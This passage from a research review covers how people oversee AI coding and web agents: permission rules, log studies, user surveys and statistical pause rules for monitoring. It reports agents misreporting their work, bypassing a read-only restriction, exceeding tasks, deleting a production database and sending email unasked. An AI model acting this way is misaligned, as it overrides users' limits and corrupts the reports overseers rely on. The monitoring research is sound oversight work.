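Many users have also set up the agent to skip some or all of the prompts. An allow-rule lets the agent run certain commands without asking. By June 2026, Anthropic found, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had rules that let the agent run any script in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers these rules practically equivalent to allowing everything, because a script can delete files or send data elsewhere. The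 share of users with allow-rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Standing permissions make supervision less responsive to recent performance. If a developer allows all Python scripts in March and one damages her data in June, the agent can keep running them until she remembers the rule and removes it. Standing permissions also make the 97 percent figure harder to interpret, because it counts only the prompts that users still see. If people mostly write rules for commands they consider harmless, the remaining prompts should be riskier on average and people should refuse more of them, which makes the apparent fall in refusals slightly more worrying.

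### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions from May and June 2026, before auto mode became the default. All the sessions came from accounts that had opted in to data use, and Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged them for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. At that level or above, 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions contained harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

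These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flagged all 63 in each mode that contained serious unintended harm. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not report how often the pipeline flagged sessions in each mode. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer stretches, which might give the pipeline more to flag.

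Users also chose the mode themselves, which could have biased the comparison in either direction. If they followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes manually, manual sessions would have included more work in which severe harm is possible and would look worse even if the reviewers were careful. But people who turned on auto mode may have given the agent longer and more ambitious tasks, with more opportunities for harm in each session.

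Allow-rules make the comparison even harder to interpret. In manual mode, a broad rule lets a dangerous script run without a prompt, whereas auto mode ignores such rules and checks the script. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from actions that nobody reviewed, in which case the figures would reflect the danger of broad permissions more than the weakness of human review. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers found an effect in the same direction, which makes the result more believable, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much harm a particular user would avoid by switching to auto mode.

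### What people do after a particular error

None of these figures shows how a user responds to a particular error. A user's experience with a product doesn't indicate how well it has performed recently, because her 750th session may follow a month without mistakes or come the day after the agent deleted her files. To measure how users respond to errors, a study would have to identify when each user noticed one and compare how closely she checked similar tasks before and after. It would also need a comparison group of users who saw no error at that time, because supervision might have changed anyway.

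No log study found so far does all of this. The closest is *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, in which Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects, including part of the SWE-chat data. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did, and a second pass to discard those without supporting evidence in the conversation. This left 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers checked a sample of these and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

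About 90 percent of the errors only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. Only 1,504 episodes recorded how the problem ended. In 91 percent of those, the agent fixed it after the developer objected, in 3 percent the agent corrected itself, and in 5.5 percent the developer took over. Developers who notice an error therefore usually seem to tell the agent and let it try again. Tang and colleagues warn that they probably undercount takeovers, because a developer who rewrites the code without saying so leaves no trace in the chat.

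The type of error affected how often people took over. When the agent had done more than the developer asked, developers took over in 13 percent of the episodes with a visible resolution. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking an undo button is easier than explaining to the agent what to put back. If so, the decision to take over depends on convenience as well as trust. A developer who trusts the agent equally in both cases might send a message to correct a wrong calculation but remove an unwanted feature herself.

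Objections also tended to recur in the next session on the same project. After a session with at least one objection, the chance of an objection in the next session was 52 percent, compared with 34 percent after a session without one. This could mean that developers check more closely after an error and so catch more of the next ones. It could equally mean that the underlying problem was still there. Some projects may also be harder than others, or some developers more critical. If half the projects had objections in 20 percent of their sessions and the other half in 62 percent, the chances would still be about 52 and 34 percent, even if one session had no effect on the next.

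Other explanations fit the repeated errors better than a general rise in scrutiny does. Among neighbouring sessions that both had problems, malformed commands and similar operating errors were about four times as likely to appear in the second session if they had appeared in the first. For faulty code the ratio was 1.6. A developer who had become warier in general would probably object to more errors of every kind, whereas persistent faults in a project's setup, or lasting differences between projects, would more naturally lead to repeats of the same kind of error. Either way, the errors an overseer sees in one session are a reasonable guide to what to check for in the next.

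Users may misjudge an agent's record partly because of what the agent tells them. In about 23 percent of the logged episodes, the agent misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. The study counts only problems that developers objected to, so it misses any they didn't notice. The decline in objections per turn that Tang and colleagues found between February 2025 and April 2026 might therefore reflect better agents, less careful users or both.

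Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to compare how often users with different levels of expertise give up when a session goes wrong. It counts a session as troubled if there is clear evidence of failure, such as failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user, and as abandoned if it ends in failure without any code written. Apparent novices abandoned 19 percent of their troubled sessions, while users with more expertise abandoned between 5 and 7 percent. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user had a software-related job.

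Novices may stop after trouble because they cannot tell the agent what to do differently, not necessarily because they tolerate less error. Experts had better reason to continue because they recovered more often, with clear evidence of success in 15 percent of their troubled sessions compared with 4 percent for novices. The finding also qualifies the worry, based on older experiments with algorithms, that experts will take over too soon. Someone who can steer an agent after an error has less need to abandon it than someone who must accept or reject a fixed forecast.

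However, the expertise ratings came from the same transcripts as the outcomes. A model rated expertise partly on how precisely users gave directions and whether they corrected the agent, so a user who left after one vague request could look like a novice because she gave up early. The sample also averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it is unsuitable for studying whether people who abandoned a session came back, or supervised the agent differently when they did.

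### Interventions during web tasks

Users have more chance to watch an agent's individual steps when it shops, books or searches on websites. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each complete 20 tasks with an agent they could pause or override at any time. Ten tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, were the same for everyone, and participants chose the other ten. On average, the human took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a standard task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a self-chosen one.

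Participants stepped in to correct wrong clicks, break loops, enforce preferences they had not fully stated, and handle things the agent did badly, such as drop-down menus. Guo and colleagues also report that users sometimes stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, particularly on tasks they had already repeated because of earlier errors. This is the clearest sign in these records that an error can lower someone's threshold for intervening again. But it comes from participants' comments and annotations, and Guo and colleagues do not say how many people did this or how long it lasted.

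The study sorted participants into four groups by how often and how late they intervened, how many steps they took themselves, and whether they handed control back.

| Group | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never intervened |
| Takeover | Intervened seldom and late, then usually finished the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Intervened often and took many steps, sometimes handing control back |
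| Collaborative | Intervened selectively and early, and consistently handed control back |

The boundaries between the four groups are somewhat arbitrary, because Guo and colleagues studied only 20 people and set the algorithm to find four groups. The differences still matter for interpreting interventions, since a late takeover might look like a collapse of trust when it is just how that person prefers to finish a task. Researchers would have to compare each person with their own usual behaviour to detect an effect of recent errors.

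Guo and colleagues also trained language models to predict the steps at which people would intervene. Their best model was right on 85.3 percent of steps. People intervened on only about one step in seven, so a rule that always predicts no intervention got the same score. The model was better than that rule at identifying interventions, but its F1 score for them, which combines the share of interventions it caught with the share of its predicted interventions that were right, was only 0.30 out of 1. The model was given only the current page and the earlier steps of the same task, so it could not learn whether an error in one task made a person quicker to intervene in later ones.

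An agent that used these predictions to decide when to consult the user received ratings 36.8 percent higher than the original agent. Only 16 people rated it, four from the original group, and the ratings don't measure whether users caught more errors. A model trained on when people intervene will also learn their mistakes, so it may fail to consult them when they would have missed a problem.

### Overriding a wrong risk score

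Records of staff who can override an algorithm are useful for studying intervention thresholds only when researchers know which of its recommendations were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, had this information for a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to display some incorrect scores. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

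The workers had the call and the family's records, as well as the score, as evidence about each case. This probably explains why they did better than Anthropic's testers, who had little more than the text of a command and nothing of their own at risk. The workers overrode wrong scores more often than right ones, which is evidence of sensitivity in signal detection terms. It does not show that a wrong score made anyone more suspicious of the next one. To test that, the researchers would have had to follow individual workers from one score to the next. Even then, a worker could only have reacted to an error she had recognised.

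## Surveys: what users say they change after an agent fails

Logs rarely show whether users noticed an error or what they decided to do about it. Researchers can ask users, but users may misremember or guess. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) first collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. They looked for accounts of an agent carrying out a task in a way its user had not expected, and excluded complaints that a model wasn't good enough.

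The team listed the kinds of failure they found in 120 posts, then used a language model to search thousands more for kinds they had missed. The final list has 23 kinds. A classifier found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. The most common were continuing without making progress (15 percent), ignoring an explicit instruction (13 percent) and departing from the expected procedure or plan (12 percent).

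Reddit posts are a poor guide to how common each failure is, so Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 frequent users of agents in July and August 2026. Each participant read a definition and a short scenario for each of five kinds of failure. They said whether they had experienced the failure, then rated on five-point scales how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks again. This produced 365 ratings, 14 to 17 for each kind of failure.

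### Which failures put people off

Participants were least willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed a security control. In one scenario, a user tells a coding agent that a folder is read-only, and the agent gives itself permission to write there and overwrites a file. Willingness to delegate after such failures averaged 2.14 out of 5, 0.9 points lower than after other kinds of failure. Participants also rated these failures the most serious, at 4.24, just ahead of exposing private information at 4.14. They rated needless requests for confirmation much less serious, at 1.93.

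Only 5 of the 17 people who rated security bypasses had experienced one, and participants were generally less willing to delegate after failures they had only imagined than after ones they had experienced. This would account for roughly 0.2 points of the 0.9-point gap, so most of the gap probably comes from the kind of failure.

Participants tended to judge the more serious failures harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds. Examples include taking a consequential step without asking and reporting work the agent never did. Part of the correlation may again reflect experience, since people who had not encountered a failure rated it both more serious and harder to notice.

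If the pattern holds, a clean recent record is least informative about the most serious failures. More checking may not help much. Under the cost rule, an error that does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, but that a check is only a tenth as likely to catch, has the same threshold. An overseer may do better to remove the agent's ability to cause that kind of damage.

### Why experience goes with tolerance

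People who had experienced a failure were more tolerant of it than people who had only imagined it. The table shows how the other participants' ratings differed from theirs, after adjusting for differences between participants and between kinds of failure.

| Participant's view of the failure | Ratings | Seriousness | Ease of noticing | Willingness to delegate again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had experienced it | 187 | baseline | baseline | baseline |
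| Had not, but found it plausible | 114 | +0.60 | −0.48 | −0.87 |
| Found it implausible | 64 | +0.84 | −0.34 | −0.98 |

Mittal and colleagues connect this result to the *description–experience gap*, in which people give a rare risk more weight when they read about it than when they learn about it from experience. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) illustrates the gap with a choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Most people take the certain loss when they read the odds, but most take the gamble when they learn the odds by sampling outcomes, as if they underweighted the rare loss. For events with a probability of 5 percent or less, choices differ by 13 percentage points on average between the two ways of learning.

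The comparison with agents is loose because the gambles measure how much weight people give to a rare event, whereas survey participants judged how serious a failure would be if it happened. The gap applies better to willingness to delegate, because that depends on how likely the failure is to recur. Hertwig and Wulff also report that imagining an event can make people think it more likely. However, participants who had experienced a failure also read the scenarios.

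Another explanation is that people learn how to deal with a failure by going through it. Someone who knows how to restore her files will lose less from the next deletion, so she can reasonably accept a higher chance of one. Mittal and colleagues suggest that using such remedies makes failures seem less serious.

Survivorship bias could produce the same pattern without anyone becoming more tolerant. The survey recruited people who were still using agents, most of them many times a day, so it missed anyone who had quit after a bad failure. Suppose 100 people experience a failure and their willingness to delegate again averages 3 out of 5. If 25 of them answer 1 and stop using agents, the remaining 75 average about 3.7. This increase would explain roughly three quarters of the 0.87-point gap, though a quarter is a high share of users to quit over one kind of failure.

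The questions also differed between the groups. Participants who had experienced a failure rated their own most recent incident, while the others read a scenario and rated a hypothetical one. The scenarios came from stories people had thought worth posting, including one in which an agent wiped a production database. Most people's latest incident was probably milder, which may be the simplest explanation. Researchers could test this by asking everyone to rate the same written incident. To account for survivorship, they would have to follow people from before their first serious failure and keep surveying those who quit.

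### What users change

Someone can be willing to delegate again and still supervise the agent more closely, so a survey that asked only about willingness to delegate would miss the change in supervision. One participant discarded an agent's changes after it overstepped its task, then redid the fix by hand. The participant rated the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again, but now spells out the limits of each task and reviews all changes before committing them, instead of trusting the agent's summary.

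Mittal and colleagues sorted the longer-term changes that people described. Among those who had experienced the failure, the most common remedy was to change the agent's instructions (36 percent). The choice depended on what had gone wrong. People tended to restrict an agent's permissions after it exceeded its authority, and to check its output by hand after it misreported its work or met a target without doing the real task.

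A user who adds an instruction after a failure is trying to make errors rarer, and may not have become less tolerant of them. Restricting permissions and checking by hand are better evidence that the user's threshold has changed, because both limit the agent's independence. Instructions may also be the least dependable remedy, because many of the Reddit complaints were about agents that ignored them.

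People who had only imagined a failure proposed permission changes more often than those who had experienced it. Mittal and colleagues take this as a sign that experience makes people more pragmatic. But the two groups may have proposed different remedies because they were thinking about different failures. The most widely experienced failures included flattery and excessive agreement, which no permission setting would prevent. Security bypasses, for which a permission change is an obvious remedy, were among the least experienced.

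In interviews, users also describe narrow changes after a failure. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes people who use agents as companions. One user cut an agent's permissions to read-only after it modified files on the user's computer and disrupted its own messaging connection. Another eventually lost patience with repairs because the problems kept coming back. The 17 developers Dhanorkar interviewed set limits in advance based on failures they had met or could imagine. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent entirely to itself, after it forgot earlier technical decisions and made conflicting ones.

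### Regret when nothing went wrong

Users may also want more control after an agent does a task well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) use *delegation regret* to describe when a user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without her authorisation. They had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can edit files, run commands and send messages. The students rated each task on scales from 1 to 5.

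| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without a preview or confirmation, although most considered the email's content adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send it and still expected a chance to review it first. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file without telling them. An error log would probably record all of this as successful work, so nobody could tell from the log why these users might want tighter control next time.

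Pochampally and colleagues attribute the reaction to the email to its being irreversible and visible to someone else, rather than to high stakes, because the submission check had the highest stakes but caused no such reaction. However, in the submission check the agent only recommended a file and left the final step to the student, so the difference could be between advising and acting. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways. The email also had the lowest success rating, which might explain some of the drop in trust. The low rating is a less convincing explanation for students' wish to approve the email in advance, because the schedule had the next-lowest rating and students had little wish to approve it in advance.

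The regret does not seem to have carried over to other work. If the students did the tasks in the order shown, trust rose from 3.10 to 3.95 on the next task, and the wish for approval fell from 4.65 to 2.50. In the question-answering experiment, by contrast, confidently wrong answers also lowered people's bets on other kinds of questions.

### Tolerance for an action or for an agent

These results suggest that people set their tolerance by type of action more than by agent. Answers in *Let the Agent Do It?* fit this view. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered its questions about permissions, 98 percent were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 69 percent were less willing to let an agent delete files. Fifty-six percent said they would never grant root access, which gives full control of a computer. If they mean it, no record of success would change their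 minds. But a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, so some of these boundaries may be weaker in practice.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* seems to suggest the opposite. In its survey of 203 developers, differences between people explained 28 percent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2 percent. But that 2 percent includes only differences that developers share. If half of them gave agents more autonomy in testing and the other half gave them more in planning, activity would explain none of the variation, even though every developer distinguished between the two. The remaining 70 percent may include such differences.

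An activity such as testing can also involve different actions, such as reading a file and deleting one. When the same survey asked about actions, 21 percent of developers said they often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, and 36 percent said the same about using the internet or connected tools. People probably differ in how cautious they are overall and also adjust their caution to the action.

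Developers tended to want an agent to stop and ask about the same problems that had made them intervene. Of those who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63 percent wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20 percent of the others. The survey found no significant link for risky commands. Developers were surveyed only once, so cost-conscious ones may simply have chosen both answers.

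Developers who had heard about other people's failures with agents were more likely to skip close review. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. This doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, but it is a reason to doubt that publicity alone will make them more careful.

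Some users decide how much to limit an agent before it has any track record. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) found that OpenClaw users thought of risk mainly as access to files, credentials and networks, and that they set this access when they installed the agent. One user ran it on a rented server to keep it away from personal files. A later error would change these limits only if the user went back and changed the settings.

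People may also accept serious errors because they value what AI does for them. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an interview study mostly about chatbots, people who felt that AI had expanded what they could do changed their use little, even after consequential errors. One business owner kept using a chatbot after it nearly embarrassed her in front of investors. She can use the cost rule to decide when to check its work, but whether to keep using it also depends on how much she gains from it.

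### What people forget

Before showing participants any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked them to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated that failure said they had experienced it. Across the 23 kinds of failure, how often people recalled one was essentially unrelated to how many had experienced it (rank correlation of −0.06).

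The answers covered only 14 of the 23 kinds, but this is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks, because 36 people each naming one kind at random would be expected to cover only about 18. The lack of correlation is more worrying, even though each estimate of experience is based on at most 17 people. Overseers who judge an agent's recent performance from memory may be adjusting their thresholds to the failures they remember most easily.

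Surveys are also a poor way to find out whether people do what they say. The students in the OpenClaw study strongly agreed that they would prefer to approve important actions (4.60 out of 5), but they did not have to deal with approval prompts. Claude Code users do, and they approve nearly all of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* might have provided more evidence about how people react to surprises, but it dropped its survey question on unexpected agent behaviour because the fixed answers seemed too restrictive.

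## The statistics of a pause rule

A written rule such as "pause the agent after too many serious errors" doesn't depend on what overseers remember. But people who write such rules often can't say how frequently their rule will pause an agent that is working normally, or how long it will let a failing one run. A team can calculate both once it decides which errors count, over what window, how many trigger a pause, how many are normal, and how large a deterioration is worth catching.

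### A daily limit

Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a day and normally makes two serious errors. If errors are rare and independent, the number in a day follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ errors, the probability of exactly *n* is

e^(−λ) λⁿ/*n*!.

With an average of two errors a day, the probability of six or more in a day is 0.017, so a rule that pauses the agent at six will stop a healthy agent about once in 60 days. If the error rate triples, that probability rises to 0.55, and the rule takes about 1.8 days on average to detect the increase. Statisticians call these two figures *average run lengths*, which *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) defines as the mean number of plotted points until the first alarm.

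The table shows what happens with other limits and with a longer window.

| Pause the agent at | Average time between false pauses | Average time to catch a tripled rate | Average time to catch a 50 percent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 errors in a day | 7 days | 1.2 days | 2.8 days |
| 6 errors in a day | 60 days | 1.8 days | 12 days |
| 7 errors in a day | 221 days | 2.5 days | 30 days |
| 19 errors in a week | 60 days | 7 days | 10 days |

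Lowering the daily limit from six to four would catch a tripled rate about 0.6 days sooner, preventing 2.5 serious errors. It would also add about 46 false pauses a year. If the agent deteriorates this badly once a year, the lower limit is worthwhile only if 2.5 serious errors do more harm than 46 false pauses.

The weekly rule produces false pauses as often as the daily limit of six. It catches a 50 percent rise slightly sooner because a small excess is easier to detect in a larger total. But it is much slower to catch a tripled rate if the team adds up the errors only at the end of each week. If the increase begins at the start of a week, pausing as soon as the week's count reaches 19 would cut that delay to a little over three days.

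The limit should also scale with the workload. If the agent starts doing 2,000 tasks a day at the same error rate, it will average four serious errors a day, and a limit of six will stop it about every five days. Counting errors per 1,000 tasks avoids this.

These figures assume that the team knows the normal rate. If it saw 20 serious errors in the first ten days, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.2 to 3.1 a day. The limit of six could then produce a false pause from once in 11 days to less than once a year. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* (Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of the same problem for a more sophisticated chart. When the limit was based on an estimated rate without allowing for its uncertainty, false alarms came more often than intended in 40 to 60 percent of simulations. More data helped little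 when events were rare. If the team has seen no errors, its estimated rate is zero, and a limit calculated from it will stop the agent at the first error.

Clustered errors, of the kind Yan and colleagues looked for, also make the calculation wrong. If the agent has one misunderstanding a day on average, and each causes exactly two serious errors, it still averages two errors a day. But three misunderstandings in a day now reach the limit of six, so the agent reaches it about once in 12 days instead of once in 60. The team could count misunderstandings instead, but someone would have to decide which errors share a cause. A simpler check is to count how many days in the past few months of normal operation would have reached the limit.

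### Adding up small excesses

A daily limit ignores everything that happened the day before. Five errors a day for a week would never trigger a pause at six, although the agent would be making two and a half times as many errors as usual. The *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, deals with this by carrying any excess forward. Heidema and colleagues give the formula as

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *Y*ₜ − *k*),

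where *Y*ₜ is today's count, *C*ₜ is the running sum, and *k* is an allowance that lies between the normal rate and the rate worth catching. Their standard choice for *k* is (λ₁ − λ₀)/ln(λ₁/λ₀). To catch a rise from two errors a day to four, this is 2.9, which the team can round to 3. Suppose it pauses the agent when the sum reaches 5.

| Day | Errors | Calculation | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
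| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 + 5 − 3 = 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 + 4 − 3 = 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 + 5 − 3 = 6 | 6 (pause) |

No single day reached six errors, but the last five days averaged 4.2. Because the sum never falls below zero, a good month doesn't offset later errors and hide a deterioration.

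With these settings, a healthy agent triggers a false pause about once in 188 days, somewhat more often than with a daily limit of seven. But the chart catches a 50 percent rise in the rate in about 15 days, compared with 30 for the daily limit, and a tripled rate in 2.3 days, compared with 2.5. CUSUM is therefore most useful for small, lasting changes. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) found the same with escalator faults. Its CUSUM chart signalled a change by the 16th observation even under strict settings, while a chart that judged each observation separately never signalled one.

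A developer who runs a few tasks a day can update the sum after each task. *CUSUM* describes a simple version for procedures with a 90 percent success target, in which each failure adds 0.9 and each success subtracts 0.1. The version in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, scores each result by how much more likely it is at the bad rate than at the acceptable one. If the acceptable error rate is 1 percent and the bad rate is 3 percent, an error adds ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.10, and a clean task subtracts about 0.02, so it takes 54 clean tasks to offset one error.

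### Checking after every result

Some teams instead run an ordinary significance test on the recent error rate and pause the agent if *p* falls below 0.05. This test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the team runs it once, on an amount of data it chose in advance. If the team ran the test separately on each day's data for two weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 51 percent. If it retests a growing record, each test reuses earlier data, so the chance rises more slowly, but it keeps rising. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) calls ordinary *p*-values "wholly unreliable" for people who act on them while continuously monitoring an experiment.

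In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a rolling test again after every new score from an AI judge. The test raised a false alarm in 75 percent of unchanging score streams on one dataset and 67 percent on another. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found that the false alarm rate was severely inflated even with less frequent checks. Its simulation contained no true effect and repeated the test after every ten survey respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th.

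A *sequential test* remains valid however often someone checks the results. One way to build one is to imagine a bet against the agent. The developer starts with $1 and bets that the error rate is 3 percent rather than 1 percent. Each error multiplies her money by 0.03/0.01, or 3, and each clean task multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the true rate is 1 percent, the bet is fair, since 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.97/0.99 = 1. Under Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, a fair bet has at most a 5 percent chance of *ever* turning $1 into $20. She can therefore check after every task and pause the agent when she reaches $20. Three errors in the first 17 tasks would get her there, as would four in the first 72.

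In exchange for this guarantee, the test reacts slowly to new errors after a long clean record. After 500 clean tasks, the developer has less than a hundredth of a cent left, and it would take 13 errors in a row to reach $20. The per-task CUSUM uses the logarithms of the same multipliers but restarts at zero, so it would react much sooner, but it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. A sequential test suits a trial of a new version, and CUSUM suits an agent that a team expects to run for years.

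In Li's comparison, the sequential test kept false alarms at about 3 percent and detected a subtle change in the judge in 97 percent of streams on one dataset and 83 percent on the other. A method related to CUSUM, calibrated to a fixed false-alarm budget, detected the change in 8 percent and 40 percent of streams, respectively.

Repeated looks also cause false alarms within a single task when software scores each step an agent takes, because a longer run gives the score more chances to cross the limit by accident. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) records the most suspicious score in each of a set of successful runs and sets the limit high enough that few of those scores exceed it. The method needs at least 29 successful runs to be 95 percent confident that no more than 10 percent of successful runs will trigger an alarm. For 1 percent, it needs at least 299, almost exactly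 the 300 that the rule of three gives.

### When one error is enough

If the agent in the example deletes a customer's production database, the day's count of serious errors rises by only one. No sensible limit on ordinary serious errors would stop the agent, but stopping it may still be right. Suppose such a deletion costs $1 million, and the team sees a one-in-five chance that it has a lasting cause, which would produce another deletion every ten days on average. Letting the agent continue then has an expected cost of $20,000 a day. If pausing it costs less per day, the team should pause it until they have found the cause or ruled one out.

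If the team added up severity scores for the agent's errors, enough formatting slips would count as much as a deleted database, and a good week could offset the deletion. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) avoids this when deciding whether to keep a changed agent. It makes some requirements mandatory, such as limits on tool permissions, so a high average score cannot compensate for breaking one.

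A pause rule can likewise set a limit of one for a short list of events. The list has to be narrow, because a limit of one for all serious errors would pause a healthy agent on 86 percent of days.

### Separate limits for pausing and resuming

A paused agent makes no errors, so a rule that pauses it at six errors in a day and resumes it when the count falls below six will restart it the next morning, even if the fault remains. To decide whether to resume the agent, the team needs new evidence, for example from 1,000 tasks that it does under full review before any of its work takes effect.

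If the team lets the agent resume after five or fewer serious errors in those 1,000 tasks, an agent that still has a tripled error rate would pass 45 percent of the time. The daily rule would then probably pause it again within a couple of days. Engineers call this repeated switching *flapping*. With a limit of two errors for resuming, the faulty agent would pass only 6 percent of the time. A healthy agent would pass 68 percent of the time and would otherwise need another round of review. The best gap between the two limits depends on how the burden of another review compares with the harm of letting a faulty agent back into use.

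Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, tested alarms with separate limits for firing and resetting, based on a running score of trouble in 20 coding-agent runs. When the score did not fade between actions, an alarm that fired whenever the score was at least 0.7 went off a median of 18 times per run, compared with once for an alarm that could not fire again until the score had fallen below 0.5. The second alarm never fired more than three times per run in any condition tested. Its design comes from the Schmitt trigger, a 1930s electronic switch with separate levels for turning on and off. However, in the one run that people had labelled, the alarms did not match the points at which they thought someone should step in.

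The review should use new tasks. If the team fixed the agent using tasks the agent had failed, success on those tasks is weak evidence that the fix works elsewhere. Lonkar requires fresh test cases for the same reason, and another new set if anyone uses the results to adjust the agent.

The team can also watch more closely after the agent resumes. *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (2016) describes a *headstart*, which means starting the running sum above zero. If the CUSUM chart in the example starts at 3 after a pause, it takes 1.4 days instead of 2.3 to catch a rate that is still tripled. The average time to a false pause falls only from 188 to 170 days, because a healthy agent usually brings the sum back to zero within a few days.

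### What acting on an alarm is worth

A reliable alarm can still make things worse if the response to it is poor. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, work this out for a monitor that abandons an agent's attempt at a task and starts a fresh one. Let *q* be the chance that the current attempt would succeed if left alone, and *p* the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed with the remaining budget. The alarm goes off in a share τ of attempts that would fail and a share φ of those that would succeed. The change in the success rate is

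(1 − *q*)τ*p* − *q*φ(1 − *p*).

The first term counts the failures that a restart rescues, and the second counts the successes it loses. Suppose half of all attempts would succeed if left alone, and the alarm flags 90 percent of the failures and 10 percent of the successes. With this same alarm, restarting every flagged attempt lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if fresh attempts never succeed, but raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80 percent of the time.

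Jain and Vedam also ran coding agents 194 times on 19 issues from one software project. They first estimated the effect of restarting any attempt that had not succeeded after 16 of its 30 model calls. This raised one model's success rate by 2.29 points, but the whole gain came from one failed attempt on one issue. The same rule lowered a second model's success rate by 42.29 points, from 69 to 26 percent, because that model often solved problems after the 16th call. On 12 new issues, the first model gained nothing. They then compared restarting with continuing at several points in each issue. None of the 103 comparisons they could make clearly favoured either, which is unsurprising with only five attempts per issue and model. The rule they tested was a fixed time limit, so a monitor that reads the agent's work might do better, but anyone selling such a monitor should have to report what happens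 to attempts after it raises an alarm.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) directly compares responses to an alarm. Its CUSUM alarm monitored an agent on 361 desktop tasks and caught 42 percent of the agent's failures, a median of 31 steps before the end, with false alarms on 6.6 percent of successful runs. At a slightly looser limit, stopping the agent at each alarm would have lowered the share of tasks it completed from 80 to 72 percent, because it would have stopped about one successful run in ten and rescued no failed ones. When a stronger model stepped in after an alarm, at a still looser limit, 23 of 70 failed tasks succeeded on a rerun. Some of those might have succeeded without help, and the paper did not compare the result with help given at random moments.

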